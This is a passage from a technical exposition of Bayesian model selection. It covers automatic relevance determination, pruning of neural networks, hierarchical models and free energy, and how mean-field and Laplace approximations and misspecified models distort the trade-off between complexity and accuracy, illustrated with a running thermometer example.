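For one offset, when the average ȳ of n readings exceeds one standard error, ARD's estimate is ȳ − 1/(nȳ), which hardly shrinks large effects. With ten readings, ARD reduces an average of 0.5 to 0.30 and an average of 1.5 only to 1.43. A lasso with the same cut-off would subtract 0.32 from both, leaving 0.18 and 1.18. A counting penalty would leave both unchanged, but its estimate would jump from zero to 0.32 at the cut-off, whereas ARD's rises continuously from zero.

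The penalty also changes with the noise level λ. It resembles a count of nonzero weights when λ is small and the lasso when λ is large. This makes the optimisation easier, because a sharply peaked penalty creates fewer false optima when the data are precise. If the regressors are uncorrelated and equally scaled, ARD has no false optima, while a counting penalty with M weights has 2ᴹ local optima.

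With correlated regressors, the penalty on one weight depends on the others. Wipf and Nagarajan show that this helps when there are more weights than data points. Without noise, ARD's objective is lowest at the sparsest solution that reproduces the data, provided no other solution is equally sparse. No penalty that treats each weight separately can guarantee this with fewer local optima. They give an algorithm that starts from the lasso and repeatedly rescales the penalty on each weight, although it can end at a local optimum.

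However, the implied prior is odd as a statement of belief, because it depends on the noise and on which other regressors are in the analysis. Buying a steadier display gives the technician no reason to change her beliefs about a thermometer's offset.

### Does it find the true sparse model?

If the technician estimated the prior variance from the readings, they would find an offset in about 32% of tests on a perfect thermometer. Taking more readings does not lower this rate, because the cut-off of one standard error shrinks as fast as the noise in the average. ARD likewise keeps an irrelevant parameter about 32% of the time, however much data there is.

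If the technician instead fixes the prior variance at 1 and compares that model with "exactly 0", the offset survives only if

nȳ² > (1 + 1/n) ln(1 + n)

This cut-off is 1.62 standard errors with ten readings and 2.63 with 1,000. The error rate falls from about 10% to 0.9%, and approaches zero as readings accumulate. A real offset still passes the cut-off, because its nȳ² grows in proportion to n while the cut-off for nȳ² grows only as ln n. Statisticians call such a rule *consistent*, because the probability of picking the wrong model tends to zero.

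Under a fixed prior, typical offsets are about a degree however large n is, so the penalty for an unnecessary offset grows as ½ ln n. If the prior variance is estimated instead, the penalty doesn't grow, because the prior can shrink along with the noise. When an irrelevant offset survives, its estimated prior variance is ȳ² − 1/n, which is typically of the order of 1/n, so typical offsets under the prior are about as small as the noise in the average.

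The table compares four rules. The last column shows the cost of being strict, which is missing a real offset of half a degree.

| Rule for keeping an offset | Kept when the true offset is 0 (10 readings) | Kept when the true offset is 0 (1,000 readings) | Missed when the true offset is 0.5 (10 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated variance | 32% | 32% | 28% |
| Estimated variance, with an exponential hyperprior of mean 0.2 | 16% | 31% | 43% |
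| Variance fixed at 1 | 10% | 0.9% | 52% |
| Estimated variance, with a lead of at least 3 nats | 0.2% | 0.2% | 93% |

The exponential hyperprior favours small variances. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) gives the corresponding test for a regression, in which Qᵢ² − Sᵢ must exceed λ/σ² instead of zero, where σ² is the noise variance and λ sets the strength of the hyperprior. For the technician, the cut-off for nȳ² rises from 1 to 1 + λ/n, so a fixed hyperprior matters less as data accumulate, and the error rate rises back towards 32%.

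A hyperprior restores consistency if it gives a nonzero probability to the parameter being exactly zero and keeps the width of the alternative fixed. This is a *spike-and-slab* prior, and for one offset it amounts to the fixed-variance rule plus prior odds. Cai reports a similar contrast for Gaussian processes. In 2021 Jiang and Tokdar proved that a prior that explicitly selects inputs finds the right ones as data accumulate, provided the true function is not infinitely smooth. Nobody has proved this for plain ARD.

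Requiring a 3-nat lead makes false positives rare, but the rule is not consistent because their rate doesn't fall with more data. It would be consistent if the required lead grew with the sample size n, for example as ½ ln n.

*Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination* (2020) derived the 32% rate for regressions with uncorrelated regressors and checked it by simulation. In each simulated problem, 25 of the 250 regressors had real effects. The theory predicts that about 71 of the other 225 will survive despite having no effect, nearly three for every real effect, and averages over 50 trials matched the theory closely. As the noise shrank, the estimates converged on the true values, but the number of false survivors stayed the same.

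The false weights that survive do little harm to prediction, because they become tiny as the noise falls. They matter more to anyone who takes the surviving weights to be the truly nonzero ones. Discarding all weights below a small fixed size corrects the list once the noise is low enough. In signal detection, *Efficient SCA Algorithms for Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2026) does this routinely. It notes that the fitted variances may not be sparse enough, and sets the cut-off by trading false alarms against missed signals.

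Wipf and Nagarajan's result for noiseless data is consistent with these error rates. Without noise, there is no random error in the estimate of an irrelevant weight to keep it in the model. With any noise, however little, the estimate is more than one standard error from zero about a third of the time.

The false-positive rate also depends on how accurately the analyst estimates the noise variance. If the estimate is α times the true variance, the rate is 1 − erf(√(α/2)), where erf is the error function. Underestimating the variance by a factor of four raises the rate to 62%, while overestimating it by the same factor lowers the rate to about 5%. A single estimate may also be wrong for part of the data. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) points out that standard sparse Bayesian learning assumes the same noise variance for every data point, and it uses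 the evidence to sparsify the data as well as the model.

Redundant parameters cause another problem. Suppose the technician describes the offset as the sum of a sensor error and a display error, each with its own prior variance. The evidence depends only on the sum of the two variances, and is highest when that sum is 0.15. The loop assigns all of it to whichever error comes first. For the other error, Q² and S are then both 4, so adding it would not increase the evidence. The result is sparse, but the readings give no information about which error is real.

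### Pruning neural networks

Neural networks have far more weights than anyone could test one combination at a time. Marković, Friston and Kiebel (2023), in *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction*, fit a network once with a simple normal prior and then use the posterior to decide which weights to remove. Scale a weight so that its prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and let its approximate posterior have mean m and variance s. The gain in log evidence from fixing it at zero is

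−½ (ln s + m²/s)

This is the logarithm of the Savage–Dickey ratio. If the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, for example, removal raises the evidence if m is within 2.15 posterior standard deviations of zero. The cut-off rises as the posterior narrows, as it does under the technician's fixed-variance rule. The prior's scale is shared by a whole layer, so it cannot shrink to fit a single weight. The method also estimates what proportion of each layer's weights to keep and adjusts the cut-off accordingly, which makes the prior a spike-and-slab.

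One round of pruning doesn't remove enough, so Marković and colleagues alternate pruning with 500 steps of further training, for 50 rounds. They tested four kinds of image classifier, including LeNet-5 (a small network from 1998) and the more recent Vision Transformer. The data were pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

The pruned networks were about as accurate as networks trained without pruning, and in most cases their predicted probabilities matched their success rates more closely. Pruning was substantial everywhere except in LeNet-5 on the clothing pictures, where the network had few weights to begin with. The main comparison was with a *horseshoe* prior, which pulls small weights strongly towards zero and barely changes large ones, but needs extra parameters. Model reduction removed more weights than the horseshoe prior, and its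 training steps were about 30% faster on average.

These results show that many of the weights were unnecessary for the task. They give less support to the claim that the pruned networks have the highest model evidence, which Marković and colleagues infer from predictions on test data without reporting the evidence itself. The experiments also cannot measure how often the method keeps an irrelevant weight or removes a useful one, because there is no true sparse network to compare with.

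### Missing parameters and missing causes

Setting a parameter to zero removes a causal link only if the parameter represented one. In a dynamic causal model, a connection strength represents the direct influence of one brain region on another, so fixing it at zero amounts to claiming that this influence is absent.

Friston and Penny tested this on simulated recordings from four regions connected in a chain, with influence running both ways along each of the three links. They first compared the 64 models that include or omit each of the six possible two-way links, and the true model received almost all the posterior probability. They then estimated a separate prior variance for each direction of each link, without requiring the two directions to match. The variances fell to zero for the absent connections, leaving the same two-way chain.

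This is a good demonstration, but the conditions were favourable. It used the same model to generate and fit the data, and it simulated only one network. At a false-positive rate of 32%, all six absent one-way connections would be switched off only about 10% of the time if their estimates were independent, so one clean result does not establish how reliable the method is. An unrecorded region that drives two others could also make them look connected. Friston and Penny acknowledge that no search can find the best model if that model is not among the candidates.

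In an ordinary regression, a zero coefficient means only that a variable adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known. Suppose a heater warms a bath and the bath warms a thermometer. If a regression predicts the thermometer's reading from both the heater's power and the bath's temperature, the heater's coefficient may be zero even though the heater causes the reading. Conversely, if a regression predicts one thermometer's reading from that of another in the same bath, the coefficient is far from zero even though neither thermometer affects the other.

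Sparsity may not show the direction of a link either. If two normally distributed quantities are linearly related, a model in which A drives B can fit exactly as well as one in which B drives A, with the same number of nonzero parameters. To choose between them, the analyst needs an experiment that changes one of the quantities, or further assumptions about timing or noise.

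## When hierarchical models have lower free energy

Removing parameters can lower free energy, but so can adding an unknown that captures what several others have in common. In a *hierarchical model*, higher-level unknowns set the priors of lower-level ones. For example, the offsets of many thermometers might share a normal prior whose mean is also unknown and has its own prior.

### Paying once for what is shared

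Suppose a model has one shared unknown, μ, and several groups, each with its own unknown θᵢ. Once μ is known, the groups are independent of each other. The chain rule for KL divergence then splits complexity by level:

complexity = KL(Q(μ) ‖ p(μ)) + Σᵢ E_Q(μ)[KL(Q(θᵢ | μ) ‖ p(θᵢ | μ))]

The first term appears once, however many groups there are. The sum has one term for each group, and these terms are small if μ roughly predicts each θᵢ. A third level would add another term of the same kind.

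Suppose the technician opens a box of 20 thermometers of a new make and takes one reading from each, with a noise variance of 1 as before. The readings average 5 degrees too high, and their variance around that average is 1.25. She compares two models:

- In the independent model, each offset has its own normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100.
- In the hierarchical model, the offsets vary around a shared mean with a variance of 0.25, and only the shared mean has the broad prior with mean 0 and variance 100.

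In the independent model, each reading has a variance of 101 around zero. The squared readings add up to 525, so the log evidence is

−10 ln(2π × 101) − 525/202 = −67.1

In the hierarchical model, the readings have a variance of 1.25 around the shared mean. The log evidence is

−½ [20 ln 2π + 19 ln 1.25 + ln 2001.25 + 25/1.25 + 500/2001.25] = −34.4

Here 25 is the sum of the squared deviations from the average, 500 is 20 × 5², and 2001.25 is 1.25 + 20 × 100. The hierarchical model's free energy is lower by 32.7 nats, and the table shows where the difference comes from.

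| | Independent model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the shared mean | – | 3.31 |
| Complexity of the 20 offsets | 38.82 | 2.33 |
| Accuracy | −28.31 | −28.78 |
| Log evidence | −67.13 | −34.42 |

The hierarchical model fits the readings slightly worse, so its advantage comes entirely from lower complexity. Learning each offset adds 1.94 nats of complexity in the independent model but only 0.12 once the shared mean is known. Learning the shared mean adds 3.31 nats, regardless of the number of thermometers. With one thermometer, the two models would have almost the same free energy. With two, at the same average and variance, the hierarchical model's free energy would be 1.0 nat lower, and each further thermometer would widen the gap by 1.6 to 1.8 nats.

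Part of the gap comes from the very broad independent priors. If the technician keeps them centred on zero but gives them the variance that best fits the readings, about 25, the independent model improves to −61.1, still 26.6 nats behind the hierarchical model. If she had known in advance that offsets of this make have a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.25, independent priors with those values would have scored −30.6, which is 3.8 nats better than the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model is useful because she did not know these values.

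Averaging over the shared mean gives a joint prior in which each offset has a variance of 100.25 and every pair has a covariance of 100. A model with that prior and no upper level would have the same evidence. The readings therefore support a strong dependence between the offsets, and the upper level is a convenient way to express it.

### When the groups have nothing in common

Suppose another box holds 20 faulty thermometers of different makes. Their readings average 0 and have a variance of 101, just as the independent model predicts. That model scores −74.5, while the hierarchical model scores −832.3. The hierarchical model does worse because it assumes that the offsets lie within a degree or so of each other, when the offsets in this box are typically 10 degrees from their average.

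Nearly all of this loss comes from fixing the between-group variance at 0.25. The table shows what happens if the technician estimates it instead.

| Model | Log evidence, one make | Log evidence, mixed makes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent offsets | −67.1 | −74.5 |
| Shared mean, between-group variance fixed at 0.25 | −34.4 | −832.3 |
| Shared mean, between-group variance set to its best value | −34.4 | −76.0 |
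| Shared mean, between-group variance averaged over a hyperprior | −35.7 | −78.9 |

For the mixed box, the best between-group variance is about 105. With a variance that large, the shared mean provides little information about any one offset, so the hierarchical model behaves almost like the independent model.

Picking the best variance favours the hierarchy, because it fits part of the prior to the data without a penalty. The last row avoids this by spreading a hyperprior evenly over the logarithm of the variance, for variances from 0.01 to 10,000. The flexible hierarchy's free energy is then 4.3 nats higher than the independent model's on the mixed box, but 31.5 nats lower on the box of one make. The limits of the hyperprior also have to be chosen, so the regress of hyperpriors remains.

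A hierarchical model has lower free energy than a flat one when the groups share something that the upper level can represent. Adding levels does not lower free energy in general.

### Parametric empirical Bayes

*Parametric empirical Bayes* estimates a shared prior from many groups while keeping the prior's form fixed, for example as a normal distribution. The fixed form prevents the prior from breaking up into separate points, which happens when the form is unrestricted.

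Sharing a prior changes the estimates as well as the evidence. Suppose one thermometer in the box containing a single make reads 7 degrees too high. The independent model estimates its offset as 6.9 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The hierarchical model estimates it as 5.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the readings from the other 19 thermometers make it likely that most of the extra 2 degrees is noise.

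In brain imaging, each group is usually one person's data. Friston and colleagues use Bayesian model reduction to avoid refitting every person's model whenever the group-level estimates change:

1. Fit each person's model separately, with a broad prior.
2. Pass the posterior means and covariances up to a group-level model.
3. For any proposed group-level values, work out the prior they imply for each person, and compute the evidence under that prior without refitting.
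4. Search for the group-level posterior with the lowest free energy.

The 2016 simulation of brain recordings from 16 people also tested this procedure. In half of the people, the simulation altered some of the 158 neuronal parameters. The method correctly identified the connections that differed between the two halves. The group-level step took a few seconds.

Friston and colleagues also split free energy by level, but they average the upper level's predictions into one prior and then measure how far the lower-level posterior diverges from it. The chain rule instead averages the posterior's divergences from the individual predictions. Averaging the predictions first can only lower the complexity, so the total may fall below the negative log evidence and no longer be an upper bound on it. In the box of one make, using the exact posterior for the shared mean, their formula overstates the log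 evidence by 0.15 nats. This error is harmless here but could matter in a close comparison.

### Learning the general before the particular

In a hierarchical model, a learner can find out what the cases have in common before it knows the individual cases, because every case carries information about the shared quantity.

After one reading from each of the 20 thermometers, the posterior standard deviation is 0.25 degrees for the shared mean and 0.49 for any one thermometer's offset. With 100 thermometers, these would be 0.11 and 0.46. Adding more thermometers cannot reduce the uncertainty about one offset below 0.45 until she takes a second reading from that thermometer.

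The cognitive scientists Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum named this effect "the blessing of abstraction". In their simulations, a learner often found the correct general theory of causality before it learned the individual causal systems. Charles Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum studied a related effect in people, who learned about new objects faster after experience with objects that had similar causal powers.

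The 20 readings are enough to estimate the shared mean at the upper level well, but they give little evidence about whether the offsets differ from each other. A model in which all 20 offsets are identical scores −34.8, only 0.4 nats below the best hierarchy. The technician also assumed from the start that the offsets had a shared mean.

The philosopher Leah Henderson and colleagues apply hierarchical models to scientific theories. In their account, a general theory sets the priors for more specific hypotheses, and observations support or undermine the general theory through their effect on those hypotheses. This plausibly explains how a broad theory's complexity can be justified, since the complexity penalty is spread over many specific hypotheses. The account is harder to apply than the thermometer example because someone has to decide which hypotheses belong under the same theory.

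Simulated agents can also reuse abstract knowledge. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that collects rewards by visiting four places in a maze in a fixed order. The places change from one block of trials to the next, but the four-step cycle stays the same. The agent's lower level contains a map of the maze, its upper level contains the cycle, and a separate table links each step to a place. When the places change, the agent only has to relearn the table.

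This agent outperformed agents that learned a separate cycle for each arrangement of places and could not reuse it, even when those agents had trained on more data. All the agents had two levels, so the extra level cannot explain the difference. The advantage came from separating the cycle, which stays the same, from the arrangement of places, which changes. The experiment does not show that abstract knowledge is learned first, because the agents had learned the map before they began the task.

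### Layers in the brain

Neuroscientists have used hierarchical models to describe the brain. Friston (2008), in *Hierarchical Models in the Brain*, described a general model made of layers, in which each layer models changing quantities and passes its output to the next. Ordinary regression and many models of time series are special cases, and one fitting procedure works for all of them. He showed that this procedure can take the form of a simple neural network and suggested that it "may provide a useful metaphor" for inference and learning in the brain.

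One such network carries out *predictive coding*. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which sends back its prediction errors. Kataoka and Doya (2026), in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, explain how this follows from minimising free energy when all the distributions are normal. Adjusting an estimate to lower free energy pulls it towards its prior and towards values that better explain the signal from below. Each pull is proportional to an error divided by its variance. The technician's estimate balances the same two pulls, weighted by precision, but she calculates it in one step.

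Neurons cannot have negative firing rates, but normal distributions allow them. Kataoka and Doya show that predictive coding still works with a wider family of priors and posteriors, including ones that rule out negative rates. They keep a normal likelihood and ignore the finer details of the posterior's shape. They also point out that with some distributions, minimising free energy does not lead to a simple rule like predictive coding.

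Their total free energy is a sum over layers. For each layer below the top, the sum includes a term for the layer's own prior and another for the prediction from the layer above, whereas the chain rule would include only the prediction from above.

This work explains how a brain could fit a layered model, but neither derivation tests whether such a model has lower free energy than one without layers, which depends on the signals the brain receives.

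### Layered models of the world

An agent that has to discover the structure of its surroundings must search many possible networks. Even ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal networks without loops. In *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, Da Costa (2024) proposes searching only among networks built by stacking a few standard parts.

One part of the model handles discrete states, such as an object's colour. These states change over time, sometimes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent observes them only indirectly. The other part handles continuous motion by switching between simple rules. A ball on a pool table, for instance, follows one rule in the open and another when it hits a cushion. Stacking the discrete parts on top of the continuous ones gives a model that describes the world at several levels of detail.

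Da Costa wants this class of models to be expressive enough for a wide range of environments and small enough to search, and he wants each model in it to be easy to interpret and to support fast learning and action. He claims that the class meets these requirements but reports no experiments of his own. The models are sparse because he restricts which networks are allowed, whereas in automatic relevance determination, minimising free energy removes connections.

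Da Costa and colleagues later call any class that meets all four requirements "universal", and acknowledge that this class is probably insufficient for many purposes. They suggest narrowing the search further with knowledge that would hold in any natural environment, for example that inanimate objects do not interact at a distance. Such knowledge lowers complexity without reducing accuracy if it is correct, but if it is wrong, it could do as much damage as the technician's small between-group variance did with the mixed box.

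*Renormalising generative models* are a narrower class, in which every level has the same form. The name comes from renormalisation in physics, which replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest. *From pixels to planning* builds such a model from images in three steps:

1. Divide each image into small blocks, and summarise each block with a few numbers rounded to fixed levels.
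2. Group neighbouring blocks in fours, and give each distinct pattern that occurs in a group its own state.
3. Treat these states as a coarser image and repeat until one group covers the whole picture.

Each group has one parent at the level above, which keeps the calculations small. For video, the method also groups successive moments, so a state near the top represents a sequence of events. One model learned from two wingbeats in a video of a dove. When it was then given only one quarter of the picture, it filled in the rest within six frames. This illustrates how one high-level state can set the priors for every part of an image, although the model was completing a video it had already learned.

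The researchers also tested the method on handwritten digits. They built the hierarchy from 13 examples of each digit and then refined it on a stream of 10,000 images, of which the model used about a fifth. The model classified 95.1% of 1,000 new images correctly. Its accuracy was 99.8% on the half with the highest evidence, which implies about 90% on the other half. The evidence for an image is therefore a good guide to whether the model will classify it correctly.

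These results do not show that the hierarchy lowered free energy. The researchers declined to benchmark their examples, saying their objective was to maximise model evidence, not performance, but they did not compare the evidence with that of a model without levels. They added levels by repeating the grouping until one group was left, and their rule for adding states favoured informative links between levels.

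A hierarchy may compress very little, as a version of the video game Pong shows. From 21,280 frames of random play, the researchers kept 1,024 that ran from one successful hit to the next without a miss. These frames made up 256 short segments at the top level, and the model needed 233 states to represent them. It then played without missing in the reported simulation. With nearly one state per segment, though, the top level was closer to a list of successful plays than to a summary of what they had in common. Much of the model's success also came from the researchers' selection of only successful plays.

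The case for using these models everywhere rests on an assumption about the world. *From pixels to planning* argues that any system whose parts interact sparsely can be described at coarser and coarser scales, so a model that reproduces how such a system generates data must allow this too. Even if that is true, it does not justify a particular way of dividing up an image. For example, two closely related neighbouring blocks may fall into different groups, and the model can then connect them only through a higher level. The paper also suggests that brains may have evolved similar structures because the world has this form, but its simulations do not test this hypothesis.

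Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues worked out what the original code does in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026). The code measures how much information each variable carries about the others and groups the most closely related ones. They describe this as a fast approximation to model selection, because the code does not compare the free energies of alternative hierarchies. It also passes only one definite state for each group up to the next level, although the theory allows for uncertainty.

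They translated the code into Python and reproduced three of the original demonstrations. This confirms that the translation is faithful but, as they say, does not independently validate the models. Comparisons with other methods are still to come. The models' inventors acknowledge that these hierarchies are "necessarily brittle" and will not recognise events unlike those they were built from, a weakness that such comparisons would need to measure.

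## How approximation and wrong models distort the trade-off

The comparisons so far assume that free energy is close enough to the negative log evidence to rank models in the same order, and that at least one candidate is roughly right about how the data arose. When either assumption fails, minimising free energy can select a worse prior. A poor approximation tends to make the selected model too simple, while a wrong assumption about the data can make it too complex.

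### An extra penalty for correlated parameters

Free energy exceeds the negative log evidence by the divergence of Q from the exact posterior. This gap can affect the ranking of models only if it differs between them. It does under a mean-field approximation, which treats parameters as independent, because the gap then depends on how strongly the parameters are correlated in each model's exact posterior.

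For two normally distributed parameters with posterior correlation r, the best mean-field Q has the right means but multiplies each variance by 1 − r². The gap is then

−½ ln(1 − r²)

The approximation adds 0.14 nats to the free energy when two parameters have a correlation of r = 0.5, 0.83 nats at r = 0.9 and 1.96 nats at r = 0.99. The log evidence does not include this penalty. If a two-parameter model with r = 0.9 has 0.5 nats more log evidence than a one-parameter model, its free energy is 0.33 nats higher, so the ranking reverses. Ten separate pairs of parameters with the same correlation would add 8.3 nats.

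The technician meets this problem when she splits her thermometer's offset into a sensor error and a display error. The split does not change the evidence, but a mean-field approximation ignores the posterior correlation between the two errors, which raises the free energy. After ten readings the correlation is −0.83 and the free energy is 0.59 nats higher. With n readings the correlation is −n/(n + 2), and the increase in free energy grows roughly as ½ ln(n/4), passing 3 nats after about 1,600 readings.

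The approximation also distorts her uncertainty. It reduces the variance of each error from 0.27 to 0.08, but raises the variance of their sum from 0.09 to 0.17, because it leaves out the negative correlation between them. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) also discusses how mean-field methods understate uncertainty about parameters, but not always about predictions.

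Fitting the prior adds another bias. Suppose the technician fixes the total prior variance of the two errors at 1 and chooses how to divide it by minimising free energy. Every division gives the same evidence, but the gap is 0.59 nats for an equal division, 0.30 if one error gets a tenth of the variance, and zero if it gets none. Minimising free energy therefore sets one error's variance to zero, purely because the approximation is more accurate without that error. MacKay warned in a 2001 note that variational methods can prune parts of a model inappropriately in this way. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, traced biased parameter estimates to the same tendency to favour parameter values at which the bound is tight.

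*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that variational methods are protected from overfitting only when fitting Q to a fixed model. Changing the hyperparameters also changes the posterior, so the common claim that variational methods cannot overfit does not apply in that case.

Dynamic causal models largely avoid the correlation penalty because, as Penny explains, their fitting method keeps the correlations between parameters and assumes independence only between the parameters and the noise levels. But the method relies on the Laplace approximation, and Penny notes that the resulting score is no longer a bound on the evidence. Suppose the logarithm of likelihood times prior falls from its peak as −θ²/2 − θ⁴. The curvature at the peak reflects only the first term, so the Laplace approximation makes the posterior too wide and overstates the log evidence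 by 0.48 nats. A lower Laplace score may therefore reflect only a larger error, whereas a lower free energy that is a true bound guarantees a higher lower bound on the evidence.

### Overpruned networks

If the weight leading out of a hidden unit in a neural network is zero, the weights leading into that unit have no effect on the output, so their posteriors can return to their priors and add no complexity. Trippe and Turner (2018) argue in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* that mean-field fitting prunes units this way far too often.

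Holding a unit's outgoing weight at zero adds about 4.1 nats of complexity if the weight's posterior standard deviation is a hundredth of its prior one. The unit's incoming weights can then stay at their priors and add none. Trippe and Turner fitted a network with 50 hidden units to a set of Boston house prices with 13 inputs. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight ended up with a narrow posterior near zero and the incoming weights ended up at their priors. Free energy fell throughout training, but the fit to the training data improved at first and then worsened, which indicates underfitting.

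One experiment tested whether real redundancy explained the pruning, using data generated from a network whose 50 units all had weights drawn from the prior. The fit started at the true weights with little uncertainty, but the method still pruned many units. With few data points, an exact posterior would have been broad over most of the outgoing weights. The approximate posterior was tightly concentrated near zero for these weights, and the resulting functions consisted of a few steps. Pruning decreased as the number of data points rose from 5 to 100.

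This simulation is better evidence than Trippe and Turner's comparison on six real data sets. In that comparison, a Q with fixed variances often predicted better than one with learned variances, and a Q that allowed correlations within each layer generally did worst, even though a more flexible Q can always reach a lower free energy. But they tuned the fixed variance on held-out data and could not use the same training technique for the most flexible Q. On the house-price data, the difference between fixed and learned variances was also about the size of the standard errors.

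Researchers have removed up to 98% of the weights from a variational network for recognising digits, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. This could mean that the task needs few weights, or that the approximation had already stopped using the rest. Trippe and Turner consider such compressibility a shortcoming of variational inference. The compressed network may still be useful, but its sparsity is weak evidence that the exact posterior or the marginal likelihood favours a sparse model.

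### Wide networks that return to the prior

The problem can become so severe that the data have no influence. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as a network's layers become wider. The exact posterior continues to fit the data as the layers widen.

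To see why, suppose the technician writes the offset as a sum of M products, a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M, which is a small linear network with M hidden units. Each a has a normal prior with variance 1, and each b has a normal prior with variance 1/M. The offset's prior has variance 1 for any M and approaches a normal distribution as M grows. With ten readings that average 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior mean therefore approaches 0.45, as before.

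Zhang and Randrianarisoa's results give the mean-field answer. Moving the estimate from zero to θ adds at least √M · |θ| nats of complexity, even if a single product supplies all of θ. The move can raise accuracy by at most 10 × 0.5 × |θ|, or 5|θ|. Once M exceeds 25, the added complexity always exceeds the gain in accuracy, so the best estimate is exactly zero. As M grows further, the variance also returns to its prior value of 1, as if the technician had taken no readings.

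Coker and colleagues' theorem covers networks of any depth with normally distributed noise, provided their activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign. In their experiment with two observations, at −1 and 1, the mean prediction of networks with more than 1,000 units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's. The theorem's bounds are too loose to be of much use for networks of ordinary size. The theorem also does not cover the popular ReLU activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set on which wide ReLU networks do learn, but on the other data they tried, wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse.

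Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, studied how priors are chosen when Q has a single variance for all D parameters. When D is much larger than the number of data points N, the data can constrain only a few directions, but the shared variance has to suit every direction. They proved that, in a regression whose weights have a prior variance of 1, the best shared variance approaches 1 as D grows. They then adapted a pretrained network with over a million weights to classify photographs from 1,000 examples. The fit with the lower free energy classified 28.6% of the test images correctly, while one with higher free energy classified 87.3% correctly. The worse classifier had the lower free energy at every prior variance they compared, so a better search over priors would not have helped.

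### When the bound ranks models correctly

These failures involve strongly dependent parameters or many more parameters than data. In a *regular* model, where different parameter values give different predictions and the posterior approaches a normal distribution, the mean-field gap approaches a constant as the number of data points, n, grows. Differences in log evidence keep growing, by about ½ ln n for each unnecessary parameter and in proportion to n for a model that cannot fit the data, so they eventually outweigh the gap.

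Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation*, prove that as the sample grows, the model with the lowest free energy tends to be the one selected by BIC, which is consistent. They also find that free energy usually approximates the evidence better than BIC does, because free energy includes the prior. In their simulations, selection by free energy was less likely than selection by BIC to discard weak effects.

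Chérief-Abdellatif (2018), in *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection*, answers a different question, which is whether the selected model's approximate posterior comes close to the distribution that produced the data. The theorem multiplies the log likelihood by a weight η between 0 and 1, and adds −ln p(m) to each model's score, where p(m) is its prior probability. If some model is true, the expected error of the selected one is at most

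[(1 + η) r_n + ln(1/p(m₀)) / n] / (1 − η)

Here m₀ is the true model and r_n is the rate at which its approximation would converge if that model were known to be true. For a mixture of K normal distributions, r_n is about K ln(nK)/n. Not knowing the true model therefore adds little to the error.

The theorem guarantees that the resulting distribution is close to the true one, but not that the method finds the true model. It also requires the approximating family to contain a distribution that is concentrated near the truth and has a complexity of at most n·r_n. Wide networks violate this condition when n is fixed, because the complexity of any useful mean-field Q grows with the width. The multiplier on r_n is 3 at η = ½, 19 at η = 0.9 and infinite at η = 1, the weight used in ordinary free energy, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that case.

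Sumio Watanabe showed that, for singular models, the complexity part of the negative log evidence grows as λ ln n, where λ, the real log canonical threshold, is at most half the number of parameters. The technician's mixture of two sources has three parameters, so BIC's penalty is 1.5 ln n. But when only one source exists and the prior on the proportions is flat, the correct λ is ¾, because the surplus source vanishes either when its proportion is zero or when its offset equals the other source's.

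A mean-field approximation can represent only one of these ways. In 2006 Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe calculated its free energy for mixtures of normal distributions. In the technician's case the coefficient is 1.5, twice the correct value and the same as BIC's. With 1,000 readings, the difference is about 5 nats. This extra penalty does no harm when there is only one source, but it would apply equally to a real second source that was hard to detect. Watanabe and Watanabe also found that surplus components empty when the prior count for each is below (d + 1)/2, where d is the number of measurements per data point. For the technician, this threshold is the switch at a count of 1. With ten measurements per point it is 5.5, so even a prior that strongly favours using every component can leave some empty.

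### When every model is wrong

A wrong model can distort the trade-off even when free energy is calculated exactly. In free energy, one nat of accuracy offsets one nat of complexity. This rate follows from Bayes' rule, which assumes that the likelihood correctly describes how the data vary around the model's predictions.

Suppose the technician has a perfect thermometer, with no offset at any temperature. She takes ten readings in ice water and one in each of ten hot baths. Unknown to her, readings in hot water are noisier: the average squared error is 1.8 in the hot baths and 0.2 in the ice water. She compares two models, both of which assume the same noise variance everywhere:

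- In the simple model there are no offsets, and the best noise variance is 1.
- In the complex model each hot bath has its own offset, drawn from a shared normal prior centred on zero. The best noise variance is 0.2 and the best prior variance is 1.6.

The complex model's log evidence is 5.1 nats higher, which gives odds of about 165 to 1 in its favour. Even BIC would subtract only 1.5 nats for its one extra fitted hyperparameter. The technician would conclude that the thermometer has a different offset in every hot bath, and would estimate each offset at 89% of a single noisy reading. The offsets raise the log evidence because they account for variation that her noise assumption rules out.

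Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*. In their regression example, about half of the data points lie exactly at the origin, where prediction is easy, and the rest are noisy, but all the models assume constant noise. A simple model contains the best available regression curve, yet the posterior favours models with many unnecessary terms, whose predictions have much larger squared errors.

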